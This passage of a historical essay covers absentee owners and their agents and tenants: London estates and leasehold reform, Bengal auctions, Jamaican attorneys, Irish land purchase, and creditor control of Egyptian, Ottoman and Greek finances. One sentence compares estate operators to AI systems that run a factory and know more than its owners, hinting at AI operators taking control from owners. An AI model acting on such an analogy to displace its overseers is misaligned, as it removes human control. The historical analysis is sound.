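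An estate could sometimes keep some control of a house after losing the title to it. The 1967 Act allowed landlords to apply for management schemes, under which the new owners still needed the estate's permission to change a house's appearance. The Grosvenors obtained such a scheme for Belgravia.

### The Duke's trustees in Strasbourg

Between April 1979 and November 1983, tenants of about 80 houses in Belgravia used the law to buy their freeholds. The second Duke's trustees, who owned about 2,000 houses there, took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights. They said the government had forced them to sell their property to other private individuals, for those individuals' benefit and for much less than it was worth.

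The trustees' facts were strong. Only three of these 80 houses had been built by the buyer or an earlier tenant, although the argument for the 1967 rules was that tenants had paid for the houses. At least 25 of the buyers sold within a year. One had paid £9,000 for a lease, bought the freehold at what the trustees reckoned was 28% of its value, and made £116,000 by selling less than a year later. The trustees put their total losses at about £2.5 million, an average of about £52,800 on each of the 28 houses priced under the 1967 rules and about £20,200 on each of the 52 priced under the 1974 rules, which were more generous to landlords.

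The trustees still lost at the European Court of Human Rights. The court accepted that a forced transfer from one private person to another can be in the public interest, and held that it would respect a legislature's view of that interest unless the view was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Compensation had to be reasonably related to the property's value, but a government pursuing social reform didn't always have to pay the full market price. The judges looked mainly at whether the law as a whole was fair, so a few undeserving buyers made little difference. They concluded that the 80 sales had not put an "excessive burden" on the trustees.

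This was a serious defeat for the principle that owners can refuse to sell, but it did less damage to the estate. By then tenants had bought about 215 of the Belgravia houses, and the trustees expected between 500 and 800 more to follow, which would still have left them with around half the houses. They also received money for each house, which they could invest elsewhere.

### What a longer lease costs

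The dispute since then has been mostly about the price. For example, suppose the owner of a flat wants to extend a lease that has 60 years left, and the flat would be worth £1 million with a very long lease. This example leaves out the ground rent, which would normally add to the price, and the tiny value of the landlord's right to get the flat back after the extension.

The landlord gives up the reversion. At a discount rate of 5%, the rate that a tribunal chose for flats in a 2006 case involving the Cadogan estate, it is worth

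£1,000,000 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰ = £53,536

Suppose the existing lease would sell for £800,000. The two interests are then worth £853,536 in separate hands, but £1 million once the tenant has the long lease. The difference is called marriage value:

£1,000,000 − (£800,000 + £53,536) = £146,464

A tenant who extends a lease or buys the freehold when the lease has 80 years or less to run must currently pay the landlord half of the "marriage value", the increase in the property's value that results from the transaction. The Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024 would abolish this payment.

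| | Current rules | Under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | £53,536 | £53,536 |
| Half the marriage value | £73,232 | £0 |
| Price of the extension | £126,768 | £53,536 |

The landlord's receipts would fall by 58%. Whether that takes something that belongs to the landlord depends on who should own the marriage value. Landlords argue that they should get a share because a buyer and seller in an open market would usually split it. But the marriage value exists only because the tenant's lease is running out, and the tenant is the only buyer who can realise it.

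A change in the discount rate could matter even more. At 3% the reversion would be worth about £169,700, so the landlord would receive more without marriage value than he does with it today. The 2024 Act lets ministers set the rate, so both sides have good reason to keep lobbying them.

### The 2024 Act in court and in Parliament

Six groups of landlords challenged the 2024 Act in the High Court. They included Cadogan, Grosvenor and Howard de Walden, according to the law firm Ashley Wilson's *High Court dismisses freeholders challenge*. The landlords objected to the loss of marriage value, to a rule that each side must pay its own costs, and to a limit on how much ground rent can count toward the price. The limit is 0.1% of the property's value a year, or £1,000 for a £1 million flat.

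The High Court dismissed all six claims in *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* on October 24, 2025. The judges relied heavily on the Belgravia case from 1986. They found that Parliament was trying to correct an unfair system, not just make homes cheaper for the people living in them, and that the compensation would still be reasonably related to market value. They also refused special treatment to two charities that had invested in freeholds. The claimants could not have had the Act struck down even if they had won, because British courts can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

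The Court of Appeal gave the landlords permission to appeal in April 2026, according to *Lease extensions*, by the law firm Ashfords. The permission covers all their grounds, and Cadogan and Grosvenor are among those appealing, as Ashley Wilson reported in *Court of Appeal grants permission to appeal*. The firm guessed that the hearing would be in late 2026 or early 2027.

The landlords have kept their marriage value in the meantime. LEASE, a government-funded advice service, explains that the new prices for lease extensions and freeholds can't take effect until another Act fixes flaws the government found in the 2024 Act. The fixes are in the Commonhold and Leasehold Reform Bill, which ministers published in draft in January 2026 and introduced in Parliament on November 19. As of December 2026, the bill had not become law.

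It would cap existing ground rents at £250 a year and reduce them to effectively nothing after 40 years. Half the leaseholders in a building could vote to convert it to commonhold, which now requires everyone's agreement. Landlords could no longer use forfeiture, the power to end a lease and take back the home if the tenant breaks its terms. In *Historic move to dismantle leasehold and transform homeownership* (2026), the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government expects the cap to apply in 2028, the new form of commonhold to be ready around 2029 and a ban on most new leasehold flats to start around 2031.

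Harry Scoffin, who founded the campaign group Free Leaseholders, thinks the bill is weak because rich freeholders have lobbied against anything stronger. He told Jaffer (2026), in *'A disastrous two-tier system' leasehold campaigners call for deeper reforms*, that buyers will want the new commonholds and avoid the old leaseholds. The ministry "completely" rejects his account and says such an old system has to be dismantled carefully. Both could be partly right, because a government that expects landlords to sue has to draft slowly, and every year of delay makes money for landlords who still collect marriage value.

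### Why the estates kept so much

London's aristocratic estates are good evidence for the hopeful view of idle owners. Landed families lost their majority in the Commons in the 1880s and the Lords' veto in 1911, but their tenants had no right to buy them out until 1967, and even then the tenants had to pay. Since 1967 Parliament has set the terms on which the estates keep their land, and it has changed them repeatedly, nearly always in the tenants' favor. The owners still have an income and a good deal of wealth, but they can't refuse a sale or insist on the market price.

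The landlords also kept some political influence after they lost control of Parliament. They had money for lawyers and advisers, and their party was often in government. Most of the people who replaced them in the Commons also owned property and wanted the courts to keep protecting it. Many freeholds belonged to charities and investment funds, whose beneficiaries were much easier to sympathize with than a duke. In the 2025 judgment, however, the judges refused to give the charities better terms than other landlords.

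Unlike bondholders, the estates also actively managed what they owned. Their offices planned streets, chose tenants, enforced repairs and rebuilt when leases ended. By the twentieth century the families largely left this work to surveyors and trustees, but somebody on the landlord's side still knew how to run the property. A surveyor who tried to keep the rents for himself would have been easy to replace.

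The tenants had their own reasons to respect the landlord's title. In the example above, the tenant has a lease worth £800,000, which she can sell or borrow against only because the courts recognize the freehold behind it. If she and her neighbors had refused to leave when their leases ended, they might have kept their homes, but no bank would have lent on leases like theirs again. A change in the law let them buy the landlord out without putting their own property at risk. This is close to Assadi's argument about shared law, and it applies here because the operators, the tenants, were owners too. Irish tenant farmers, most of whom had no long lease to protect, fought their landlords much harder, and the state eventually lent them the money to buy most of the land.

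## How absentee landlords kept agents and tenants from taking over, and where they failed

A landlord who lived far from his land depended on tenants or laborers who occupied it and knew how to work it, and on an agent who collected the money and kept the books. All of them could have lived well without him. In London, the surveyors were easy to replace and the tenants had valuable leases of their own to protect. Owners in Jamaica, Bengal and Ireland were in more danger of losing control. Some in Bengal lost whole estates to their officers, and Irish landlords eventually sold most of their land to their tenants.

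### Watching an agent from a distance

Most owners made their agents send written accounts, and sometimes paid somebody else to check them. An agent often had to find sureties, friends who promised to cover any money that went missing. Neighbors and rival agents sent the owner gossip about the estate, sometimes because they wanted the agent's job. An owner who didn't like what he heard could dismiss the agent, and the courts would make the agent leave, using troops if necessary.

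Estate accounts were less useful to absentee landlords than they looked. Islam (1973), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Landed Interest in Bengal*, describes an elaborate accounting system on Bengal's estates. A measurer listed every field in a village, with its size, soil, crop and occupier. Clerks regrouped the fields by occupier, applied the local rates to work out each tenant's rent, and recorded payments and arrears. At the end of the year they put the results for the whole estate on one very long sheet.

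An owner could check the arithmetic, but every figure depended on that first list. Village officers rented good land to influential tenants at the rate for poor land, and senior officers took a regular share of the proceeds. Many officers had inherited their jobs, and few outsiders understood the work well enough to replace them. George Blake, an indigo planter, watched the system for nineteen years and admitted he still couldn't follow it.

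### Attorneys in Jamaica

By the 1830s, absentees owned an estimated two-thirds or more of Jamaica's plantations and an even larger share of its sugar estates (Campbell 2020, *Jamaica's Plantocracy*). Most of these owners lived in Britain and gave someone on the island power of attorney. These "attorneys" were managers who needed no legal training, and many lived in the owner's great house. Enslaved people grew the sugar, and owners and managers held them by force.

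An attorney usually earned a commission on the sugar he shipped, though some received a yearly fee. The commission gave him a reason to ship as much as possible, but not to keep costs down or keep the enslaved workers alive. If he was also a merchant, he could buy the estate's supplies from himself.

Simon Taylor was one of the most successful attorneys. Higman's *Plantation Jamaica* includes a detailed case study of his management of the Golden Grove estate before the American Revolution. According to Petley's *Plantations and Homes*, Taylor called managing absentees' estates "profitable", though troublesome. He also bought sugar estates of his own, one jointly with a brother who lived in England.

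Taylor could get rich without stealing an estate, and stealing one would have been difficult. The sugar earned most of its money in Britain, where the owner's merchant sold it and knew how many barrels had arrived. Jamaican law also required an absentee's attorney to file a sworn account of each year's crop. An attorney who owned land relied on Britain's courts to protect his own titles. He and the rest of the white minority also counted on British soldiers and warships to keep control of the enslaved people, who greatly outnumbered them.

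The enslaved workers knew how to grow and boil sugar, and they had much stronger reasons than any attorney to end the owners' claims. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of them in western Jamaica rose up, many refusing to work and some burning estates. Soldiers and the island's militia crushed the rising within weeks. They killed or executed more than 500 people.

### £20 million for the slave owners

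The rising made it harder for Parliament to put off abolition. An 1833 Act ended slavery in most of the British Empire, but it forced most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. It also gave the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing. The government borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers were still paying off some of that debt in 2015.

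Slave owners had a good deal of influence. Dozens had sat in the House of Commons, and Lord Seaford, who owned the Montpelier estate in Jamaica, was a leader of the West Indian planters in Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 had cost many of the planters' allies their seats, but Parliament still compensated the owners. Other members owned land, government bonds or shares, and probably didn't want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation. The slave owners kept their land but could no longer own people. The compensation was less than half of what official valuers thought the enslaved people were worth, and part of it went to merchants who had lent to the planters.

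### Bengal's auctions

Bengal's great landholders, the zamindars, had been hereditary collectors of the land tax. In the Permanent Settlement of 1793, the East India Company, which governed Bengal, made them owners and fixed the tax on each estate forever. The Company meant to leave them a profit of about 10% of the tax. If a zamindar paid late, it auctioned his land under what became known as the "sunset law".

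Between 1794 and 1819 the government auctioned land that accounted for 68% of Bengal's yearly land tax, and 95% of these sales happened in the first ten years. Some sales were fake, because a sale cancelled most existing leases and an owner could fall behind on his tax on purpose, buy the land back under a false name and let it again on better terms. Islam excluded the known resales and the fake sales he could estimate, and concluded that about 45% of the land, measured by tax, changed hands.

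Established landowners were the largest group of buyers. Estate officers and government officials came next, followed by merchants and bankers. Many of the new owners had land scattered across Bengal, so they too had to leave it to resident managers.

### How the Raja of Dinajpur lost his estate

Radhanath, the teenage Raja of Dinajpur, had the third-largest estate in Bengal. He tried the usual precautions against his manager, Ramkanta Roy, whom British officials backed. In 1793 he appointed two clerks to check Roy's accounts, but Roy persuaded the district's new British tax collector that the audit would endanger the government's revenue. The government then forbade the Raja to dismiss any of the estate's officers. The next year it raised the age at which a landowner could take charge, which made Radhanath a minor again.

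When the Raja got the estate back in 1795, Roy had gone, but the new chief officer was Manik Chand, who had been the tax collector's personal steward. Manik's grandson had taken over Manik's old post in the collector's office. The Raja later complained that his officers had pocketed nearly 500,000 rupees of rent and left 400,000 rupees of tax unpaid. The government auctioned the estate in lots, and men from the estate's office and the collector's office bought much of it through their relatives.

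One buyer was an eleven-year-old boy, who told an investigator he had saved the money from his salary. The estate's papers showed that Roy had appointed him a record keeper when he was three. An informer called Babu Ram, hoping for a 10% reward, pressed for a full inquiry for about four years, but the government reversed only one clerk's purchases. The clerk had paid 250 rupees for two lots, which then sold for 12,335. Radhanath had died in 1801.

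The prices suggest that insiders did well elsewhere too. If an owner's yearly profit was 10% of the tax, as the government intended, then

years of profit in the price = price ÷ (0.1 × yearly tax)

| Land sold | Yearly tax (rupees) | Price (rupees) | Years of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia estate, public sales up to 1801 | 556,900 | 511,800 | about 9 |
| Dinajpur estate as a whole | about 1,500,000 | just over 900,000 | about 6 |
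| Manik Chand's known purchases | 136,334 | 67,963 | about 5 |
| Known purchases by Kalishankar Roy, chief officer of the Rajshahi estate | 168,673 | 66,785 | about 4 |

Fraud can't explain the whole difference, because the tax was heavier on some estates than on others. Not every ruined owner had dishonest officers, either. Nadia suffered drought or flood at least six times in ten years, and its Raja had inherited large debts. His family later accused two advisers of cheating them, but Islam found little support for the charge.

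The Raja of Burdwan had the largest estate in Bengal and kept most of it. His chief officer, Ram Babu, married a sister and a daughter to the Raja, who adopted Ram Babu's son as his heir, so Ram Babu had little reason to ruin the estate. The Raja also let his land permanently, at fixed rents, to thousands of leaseholders, who did most of the work of collecting from farmers. *The Bengal Patni Taluks Regulation, 1819*, published by India Code, confirmed that landlords could grant such leases.

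In 1859 the government tried to help owners who couldn't watch their agents, with an Act that let them leave money or government bonds with the tax collector to cover missed payments. Its preamble, reproduced in CaseMine's *Land-Revenue Sales Act, 1859*, mentions "the neglect or fraud of their agents" and the needs of absentees in particular. By then rents were rising quickly while the tax stayed the same. Sales for unpaid tax became rare, according to Islam's *Revenue Sale Law, 1793*, and the zamindari system lasted until 1950.

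### Irish tenants stop paying

Many Irish landlords once let large blocks of land on long leases to middlemen, who sublet it at higher rents and kept the difference. By the mid-nineteenth century most had replaced the middlemen with agents, who commonly received about 5% of the rents. Agents seldom threatened a landlord's title, but tenants eventually became a threat to it.

In the 1870s and 1880s, crop failures and American competition left many farmers unable to pay their rent, and landlords evicted many of them, as Centenaries Timeline's *14th August 1885* recounts. The Land League, founded in 1879, organized tenants to offer the rent they thought fair and to pay nothing if the landlord refused it. Neighbors shunned anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Although a landlord could easily evict one household, he would struggle to replace a whole estate's tenants if nobody dared to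 take their farms.

In 1880, local people in County Mayo refused to work for Charles Boycott, Lord Erne's agent, or to sell him anything. About 50 volunteers from Ulster came to harvest his crops, and around 1,000 soldiers and police protected them. The operation reportedly cost about £10,000 and saved crops worth perhaps £500. The troops had followed orders to protect the owner's side, but the government could hardly pay for this on every estate.

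The following year Parliament gave a new Land Commission and the courts the power to fix rents, usually for 15 years at a time. The first round of decisions cut rents by about a fifth on average. Landlords kept their titles but lost a good part of their income and much of their control over who farmed the land.

### The price of buying out the landlords

In 1885 the government set up a £5 million fund to lend tenants money to buy their farms. The loans could cover the whole price, but someone had to deposit at least a fifth of the loan as a guarantee, which a landlord could do by leaving part of his money with the Land Commission. From 1891 the government paid landlords in stock, which later fell in value, as LegalBlog.ie explains in *Land Purchase pre-1922*. By the start of the twentieth century sales had almost stopped because the landlords who wanted to sell had already sold (Cosgrove,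 2010).

Representatives of landlords and tenants met in 1902 and agreed on a more generous scheme. It became the basis of the 1903 Land Act, named after George Wyndham, the minister responsible for Ireland. Landlords now received cash, and the government added a bonus of 12% to the price. According to *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*, the average price was 22 times the yearly rent. For a farm with a rent of £50, the sums would look like this:

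| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price (22 × £50) | £1,100 |
| Government bonus (12%) | £132 |
| Landlord receives | £1,232 |
| Tenant repays (3.25% of the price) | £35.75 a year for about 68½ years |

The tenant would pay 28% less, and his family would eventually own the farm outright. If the landlord could invest his money at 4%, he would receive about £49 a year without paying an agent or chasing arrears. Both could gain because the state borrowed cheaply, while banks were unwilling to lend on Irish land. Taxpayers paid for the bonus and took on the risk that farmers would stop paying.

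By 1914, 256,735 holdings covering 9.2 million acres had changed hands under the 1903 Act and its 1909 successor, for just over £82 million, or about £9 an acre, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*. The less generous 1909 Act brought back payment in stock for new sales, and the average price fell to 19 times the rent. Tenants bought about 13.5 million acres before independence, most of Ireland's farmland, according to Findmypast's *Find your ancestors in Ireland, Land Commission Advances, 1891-1920*, though other counts are lower. Most sales were voluntary, but a public board for the poorest western districts could force some landlords to sell.

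Landlords could still use the House of Lords to block a law giving tenants the land for nothing, and British landowners had reason to fear the precedent. But many Irish tenants had gained the vote in 1884, and from 1885 Irish nationalists held about 85 seats in the Commons. Centenaries Timeline's *14th August 1903* explains that some in the government hoped farmers who owned their land would lose interest in self-government. Neither side had much reason to block a law that paid the landlords for the land.

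Selling for cash also freed the landlords from depending on their tenants. When the government of independent Ireland stopped passing the farmers' repayments on to Britain in 1932, a landlord who had taken cash in 1904 lost nothing. The two countries fought a trade war over the repayments and other disputes until 1938, when Britain accepted £10 million to settle its financial claims.

### Why operators took over in some places

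Operators in all three places knew more about the estates than the owners did, just as AI systems running a factory would know more about it than its owners. This seems to have mattered a lot in Bengal, where the great families lost more than 60% of their land between 1793 and 1819, while smaller landowners lost about 26%. Small landowners often dealt with their tenants directly, and some who couldn't write kept their accounts by cutting notches in a stick. Any officers they employed had much less paperwork in which to hide things. But the government also wanted to break up the largest estates, so the owners' lack of knowledge was only part of the reason the great families lost more.

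The number of operators who had to cooperate to take over also varied. In Dinajpur, a few dozen men in two offices were enough. Irish tenants needed whole districts to act together, and the Land League gave them a way to organize. Jamaica's attorneys competed for estates to manage, so they had little reason to combine against the owners. Enslaved workers had strong reason to rebel, but soldiers and militia killed those who tried.

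Whether absentee landlords kept control probably depended most on whose side the enforcers took. Bengal's government was quick to help landlords against tenants. After 1799, landlords and the contractors who collected rents for them could seize a tenant's goods without going to court. In 1811 one contractor took a blacksmith's cattle and sheep because the blacksmith's brother owed him a share of a crop that had never been planted. The brothers dropped their complaint because they feared he would have them jailed. But the government gave the Raja of Dinajpur little help against his own officers, because it mainly wanted its tax, and a new owner could pay that just as well.

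His officers never had to defy the courts, because the auction gave them titles as good as his. Irish farmers also got their titles from the state. This partly supports Assadi's argument. People strong or clever enough to take an estate still wanted the law to recognize them as its owners, but the law protected ownership in general much better than it protected any particular owner.

In Saint-Domingue, a French colony near Jamaica, enslaved people took over by force. They rose in 1791, defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships to enforce the former owners' claims, and Haiti agreed to pay 150 million francs to compensate them.

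## Foreign control of the finances of Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Greece

Haiti agreed to compensate the former slave owners while French warships waited offshore. Most people who lent to a foreign government could not count on a navy or a court to help them. Sovereign immunity shielded states from foreign courts, and no central court handled disputes over their debts. Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Grund explain in *The International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution* that sovereign immunity and the lack of a central court often weaken the legal value of a state's promise to repay. Creditors can now sue governments with some success, but for centuries they could not, according to Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein in *Sovereign Defaults in Court*.

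Peru had pledged its exports of guano, a fertilizer made of bird droppings, to its bondholders and then stopped paying them. One bondholder couldn't sue Peru, so in 1877 he went to court in London against the firm that sold the guano. The judges ruled against him, and one described such bonds as mere "engagements of honour".

A foreign bondholder therefore had a legal claim but nobody obvious to enforce it, so these debts are a good test of whether states pay only creditors backed by power.

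### How bondholders organized

Early in the nineteenth century, investors formed a new committee for each default, and rival committees sometimes undercut each other. In 1868 a group in London founded the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders to represent British holders in all such disputes. It gathered information about debtor countries, negotiated with their governments and called meetings at which holders could accept or reject an offer. It also pressed the London Stock Exchange not to list new loans from governments in default, which mattered because London was the world's largest market for foreign bonds.

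The Corporation could ask the British government for help but had no right to it. In 1848 Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary, had told British diplomats that the government could choose whether to take up bondholders' claims. It usually declined, partly to avoid encouraging reckless lending.

### Egypt's debt office

Egypt was formally an Ottoman province, but hereditary governors called Khedives ran it. They began borrowing in London and Paris in 1862, partly to pay for the Suez Canal, and pledged taxes, railway revenues and their family's estates as security. The largest loan, of £32 million, came in 1873. By then the Khedive had pledged nearly all the government's general revenues (Ali Coşkun Tunçer, in Pénet and Flores Zendejas 2021, *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies*). After the Ottoman government partly defaulted in October 1875, Egypt could no longer find lenders. The Khedive sold his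 Suez Canal shares to the British government for about £4 million, but in April 1876 he stopped payments on Egypt's treasury bonds.

The next month he set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a control commission. Such commissions represent foreign creditors and collect a debtor state's taxes to pay its debts. France, Italy and Austria nominated the first commissioners, while the British government refused to get involved. Egyptian officials still collected the taxes but had to hand certain revenues directly to the Caisse, including customs duties, the salt and tobacco taxes and the taxes of several provinces. The government also promised not to change these taxes or borrow again without the commissioners' consent.

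Investors weren't reassured, so the Corporation asked George Goschen, whose family's bank had issued several Egyptian loans, to negotiate for the British holders. This was the same Goschen who cut the interest on Britain's own debt twelve years later. He and a French banker, Edmond Joubert, got the Khedive to accept two controllers-general, one British and one French, to supervise the government's receipts and accounts. A five-member board with a European majority took over the railways and the port of Alexandria. The main debt shrank from £91 million to £59 million, largely because Goschen and Joubert moved parts of it into separate classes, and its interest rate fell from 7% to 6%.

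Egypt's foreign creditors also had courts that could hear claims against the government, which holders of Peruvian bonds lacked. These "mixed courts", which had foreign and Egyptian judges, opened in the mid-1870s under an agreement with the European powers. Any single commissioner of the Caisse could sue the government there. Many other foreign creditors sued and won, but the government said it had no money and generally ignored the judgments. The lawsuits also made a general settlement harder, because each creditor hoped to do better alone. Eventually the European powers agreed to stop the courts from hearing claims by creditors who rejected the common terms.

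After the harvest failed, officials in some areas collected taxes months early to meet the interest payment of May 1878, although people in southern Egypt were starving. An international inquiry blamed the country's troubles partly on arbitrary taxes, the lack of a proper budget and forced labor on the Khedive's estates. The Khedive accepted a government with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works, but soon replaced it with an all-Egyptian one. In 1879 the European powers pressed the Ottoman sultan to depose him.

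His son agreed to a new settlement, the Law of Liquidation of 1880, which cut interest on the main debt to 4% and reserved roughly half of the state's revenue for creditors.

### Whether Britain invaded for the bondholders

The settlement angered many Egyptians. Landowners feared higher taxes and the loss of land for unpaid debts. Europeans were taking jobs in the civil service, and spending cuts had put army officers out of work. In 1881 these groups united behind Colonel Ahmed Urabi. After riots in Alexandria in June 1882 killed dozens of Europeans, a British fleet bombarded the city. In September British troops defeated Urabi's army.

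Historians still disagree about why Britain invaded Egypt in 1882. The economist J. A. Hobson argued in 1902 that investors had pushed Britain into imperial adventures such as this one. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher replied in 1961 that ministers mainly wanted to protect the Suez Canal, the route to India. In 1986 A. G. Hopkins again emphasized Britain's economic interests and argued that Urabi had not really threatened the canal. William Gladstone, the prime minister in 1882, had more than a third of his investments in Ottoman bonds secured on Egypt's yearly tribute to the sultan. These bonds gave him a possible motive, but they don't show that he invaded to protect them.

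Tunçer thinks fear for the debt settlement helped trigger the invasion. But French investors also held a great deal of Egyptian debt, and the French parliament refused to pay for even a small expedition. Debt explains quite well why Europeans were running much of Egypt's government and why Urabi's supporters wanted them out, but it doesn't explain as well why only Britain invaded.

In 1896 the Caisse's commissioners voted four to two to give £500,000 of its reserves to a British-led military campaign in Sudan. The French and Russian members voted against it, and creditors took the case to the mixed courts, which ordered Egypt to return the money. Egypt did so with help from the British treasury. This is good evidence that legal rights could restrain even an occupying army, although the military power of France and Russia may also have influenced Britain.

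Tunisia had come under a similar commission of French, British and Italian creditors in 1869, and France made the country a protectorate in 1881. Tunçer argues that the commissions in Tunisia and Egypt hindered colonization rather than helped it, because they gave rival powers a say. Investors preferred control by a single power, and the extra interest on Tunisian and Egyptian bonds over French and British ones fell once France had taken charge of Tunisia and Britain of Egypt.

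### From an Ottoman tobacco field to a bondholder

The Ottoman Empire's creditors got much more control over tax collection, without an invasion. In October 1875 the government announced that it would pay only half of its interest in cash, and within months it had stopped paying on most of its bonds. After the empire lost a war with Russia, the bondholders' representatives went to Istanbul to negotiate. The resulting Decree of Muharrem of December 1881 cut the debt from about £191 million to £106 million and created the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, which collected taxes itself.

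British, Dutch, French, German, Austrian, Italian and Ottoman creditors all had representatives on the council of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Bondholders' organizations and banks, rather than governments, chose most of them. The Ottoman government sent a commissioner who could advise but not vote. Knowledge (XXG)'s online encyclopedia entry *Ottoman Public Debt Administration* reports that the Administration employed 5,000 officials and later as many as 9,000, more than the empire's finance ministry.

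The Administration received revenue from salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, fish and silk. In 1883 the government and the Administration leased the tobacco monopoly to the Régie, a company owned by European banks. A farmer near the Black Sea needed the Régie's permission to plant tobacco. Its inspectors estimated his crop, and after the harvest he had to bring the leaf to a company warehouse and either sell it to the Régie or export it. The Régie made cigarettes and sold them through licensed shops. Its monopoly let it pay farmers less and charge smokers more than it could have with competitors.

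The Régie owed the Administration 750,000 Turkish liras a year, whatever its profits. The Administration added this to its other revenues, then deducted its expenses and the share of some local bankers, who ranked ahead of other creditors. It spent four-fifths of what was left on interest and the rest on buying back debt. Banks in London, Paris and other cities paid each bondholder who handed in an interest coupon.

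Many farmers and smokers dealt with smugglers instead. The Régie hired thousands of armed guards, and their fights with smugglers killed many people. Ottoman officials often gave the guards little help, perhaps because the state gained so little from their success. Salt had long been smuggled too. In *Salt of the Empire*, Bayraktar (2023) argues that the Ottomans created the salt monopoly and that its survival depended on how much revenue the government wanted and how readily people turned to illegal salt. When the creditors took over the monopoly in 1881, they also had to deal with the smuggling.

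The Ottoman government could soon borrow again at around 5%, roughly half of what it had often paid before the default. Tunçer thinks the Administration succeeded partly because its council included creditors from many countries, although a similar mix caused trouble in Egypt and Tunisia. A possible reason for the difference is that no single power was strong enough in Istanbul to push the others out.

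### Greece after a lost war

Greece defaulted in December 1893 and cut its payments to 30% of the interest due. Bondholders complained for more than three years without getting a settlement. In 1897 Greece lost a war with the Ottoman Empire and had to pay an indemnity, which it couldn't do without a new loan. Germany, where many of the bondholders lived, insisted on foreign control of Greece's finances as part of the peace.

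The International Financial Commission began work in Athens in 1898. Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia each named one of its six members. It had a much smaller staff than the Ottoman administration because a Greek company, supervised by the commission, collected many of the revenues. These came from state monopolies on salt, kerosene, matches, playing cards, cigarette paper and the emery of Naxos, and from tobacco and stamp duties. The customs duties of Piraeus, the port of Athens, provided further security. Britain, France and Russia guaranteed the new loan, so Greece could borrow at 2.5%. Holders of most of the old bonds were entitled to only about a third of their original interest, plus part of any surplus.

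The table below shows roughly what these settlements meant for someone with £1,000 of bonds. The Ottoman and Greek rows assume the bonds had paid 5%. Terms differed between loans, so the Ottoman row uses the average cut in the debt.

| Debtor | Yearly interest before | Yearly interest after |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | £70 | £60 from 1876, £40 from 1880 |
| Ottoman Empire | £50 | about £5.55 at first, and at most about £22 |
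| Greece | £50 | about £16, plus a share of any surplus |

The bondholders had lost a large part of their income, but as a group they had gained control, which is the opposite of what usually happens to absentee owners. Like the shareholders of Genoa's Casa di San Giorgio, they came to run the taxes that paid them, although the Genoese had been taxing their own city.

### Gunboats or reputation

Economists disagree about why governments repaid foreign lenders. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) studies the period from 1870 to 1913, when some defaulters faced gunboats or "fiscal house arrest". It finds that after such a "supersanction", countries managed their budgets better and spent no additional time in default, and the estimated risk of default on their new bonds fell sharply.

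An earlier paper by Mitchener and Weidenmier looked at the threat of intervention in Latin America. In December 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States might step in when countries there failed to meet their obligations, partly to keep European navies away. Early the next year, American officials took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses and began sending part of the revenue to creditors. Bond prices in countries under American influence rose by an average of 74% in the year after the announcement, though some of these bonds had been very cheap, and a 74% rise takes a £20 bond only to £34.80. Mitchener and Weidenmier conclude that gunboats and the threat of lost sovereignty were the main reasons that debtors settled.

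Tomz (2007) examined lending over several centuries and found little evidence that creditors used military threats, trade sanctions or joint boycotts to make governments pay. In his account, governments repaid mainly to protect their reputations. Lenders watch how a government behaves, especially in hard times, and charge higher interest if they think it is likely to default. Each lender has a selfish reason to avoid a bad borrower, so lenders don't need to organize a boycott.

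Tomz compared 30 governments that were borrowing in 1872. New borrowers and those with a history of default paid more than 8%, while those with good records paid around 5.5%. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece managed to borrow while still in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia.

Higher interest on new loans is, by itself, a fairly weak punishment for default. Suppose a government owes £10 million at 5.5%. If it defaults completely, it saves £550,000 a year. If its bad reputation adds 2.5 percentage points to the interest rate on new loans, it would have to borrow another £22 million before the extra interest equalled that saving. Losing access to new loans is a more serious threat, but mainly for a government that needs them.

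Much of the argument is about which cases count as intervention on behalf of bondholders. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902, and a 2024 review of Sebastian Grund's *Sovereign Debt Restructuring and the Law* describes this as an attempt to get their bondholders repaid. Tomz thinks the blockade was really about injuries to foreigners and their property. By the end, the blockading powers' demands covered both the bonds and the injuries. Several other countries whose citizens had claims, including France and the United States, stayed out of the blockade, and in 1904 a tribunal at The Hague ruled that the blockading powers should be paid first.

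Tomz found no sign that investors avoided countries that nobody could threaten, or that strong creditors collected more often than weak ones, as we would expect if force explained repayment. In *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, Weidenmier (2004) similarly concluded from the Confederacy's debts in the American Civil War that gunboats could support only a small amount of lending. He found that the Confederacy kept paying its cotton bonds until March 1865, weeks before its capital fell, because it needed guns and its suppliers had cut off credit. But these bonds funded less than 2% of its spending.

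Many defaulters ignored the threat of sanctions for a long time. Honduras stopped paying in 1873 and didn't settle until 1926. A defender of the sanctions view could reply that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, and that creditors may not have needed to threaten governments that already knew what had happened in Egypt. This reply is hard to test, and it can't explain the long defaults.

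Tunçer lists nine prominent defaults between 1868 and 1898. Tunisia, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Greece and Serbia then had to accept foreign financial control, but Spain, Argentina, Portugal and Brazil did not. The first five were weak states in a region where the great powers were already competing, so power clearly affected which states lost control of their taxes. Their later success in borrowing is weaker evidence for sanctions than it seems, because most of them had also just had their debts reduced, which makes almost any borrower a better risk.

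The two explanations overlap. The Ottoman and Greek governments accepted foreign tax officials partly because they needed to borrow again and nobody trusted their promises to repay. Foreign control gave new lenders the security they lacked. This worked rather well for small investors, since a Dutch widow with Ottoman bonds, like the spinster with her Consols, got the same terms as better-connected holders. But she would have had much less protection if the government had never needed another loan.

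### How the commissions lost their power

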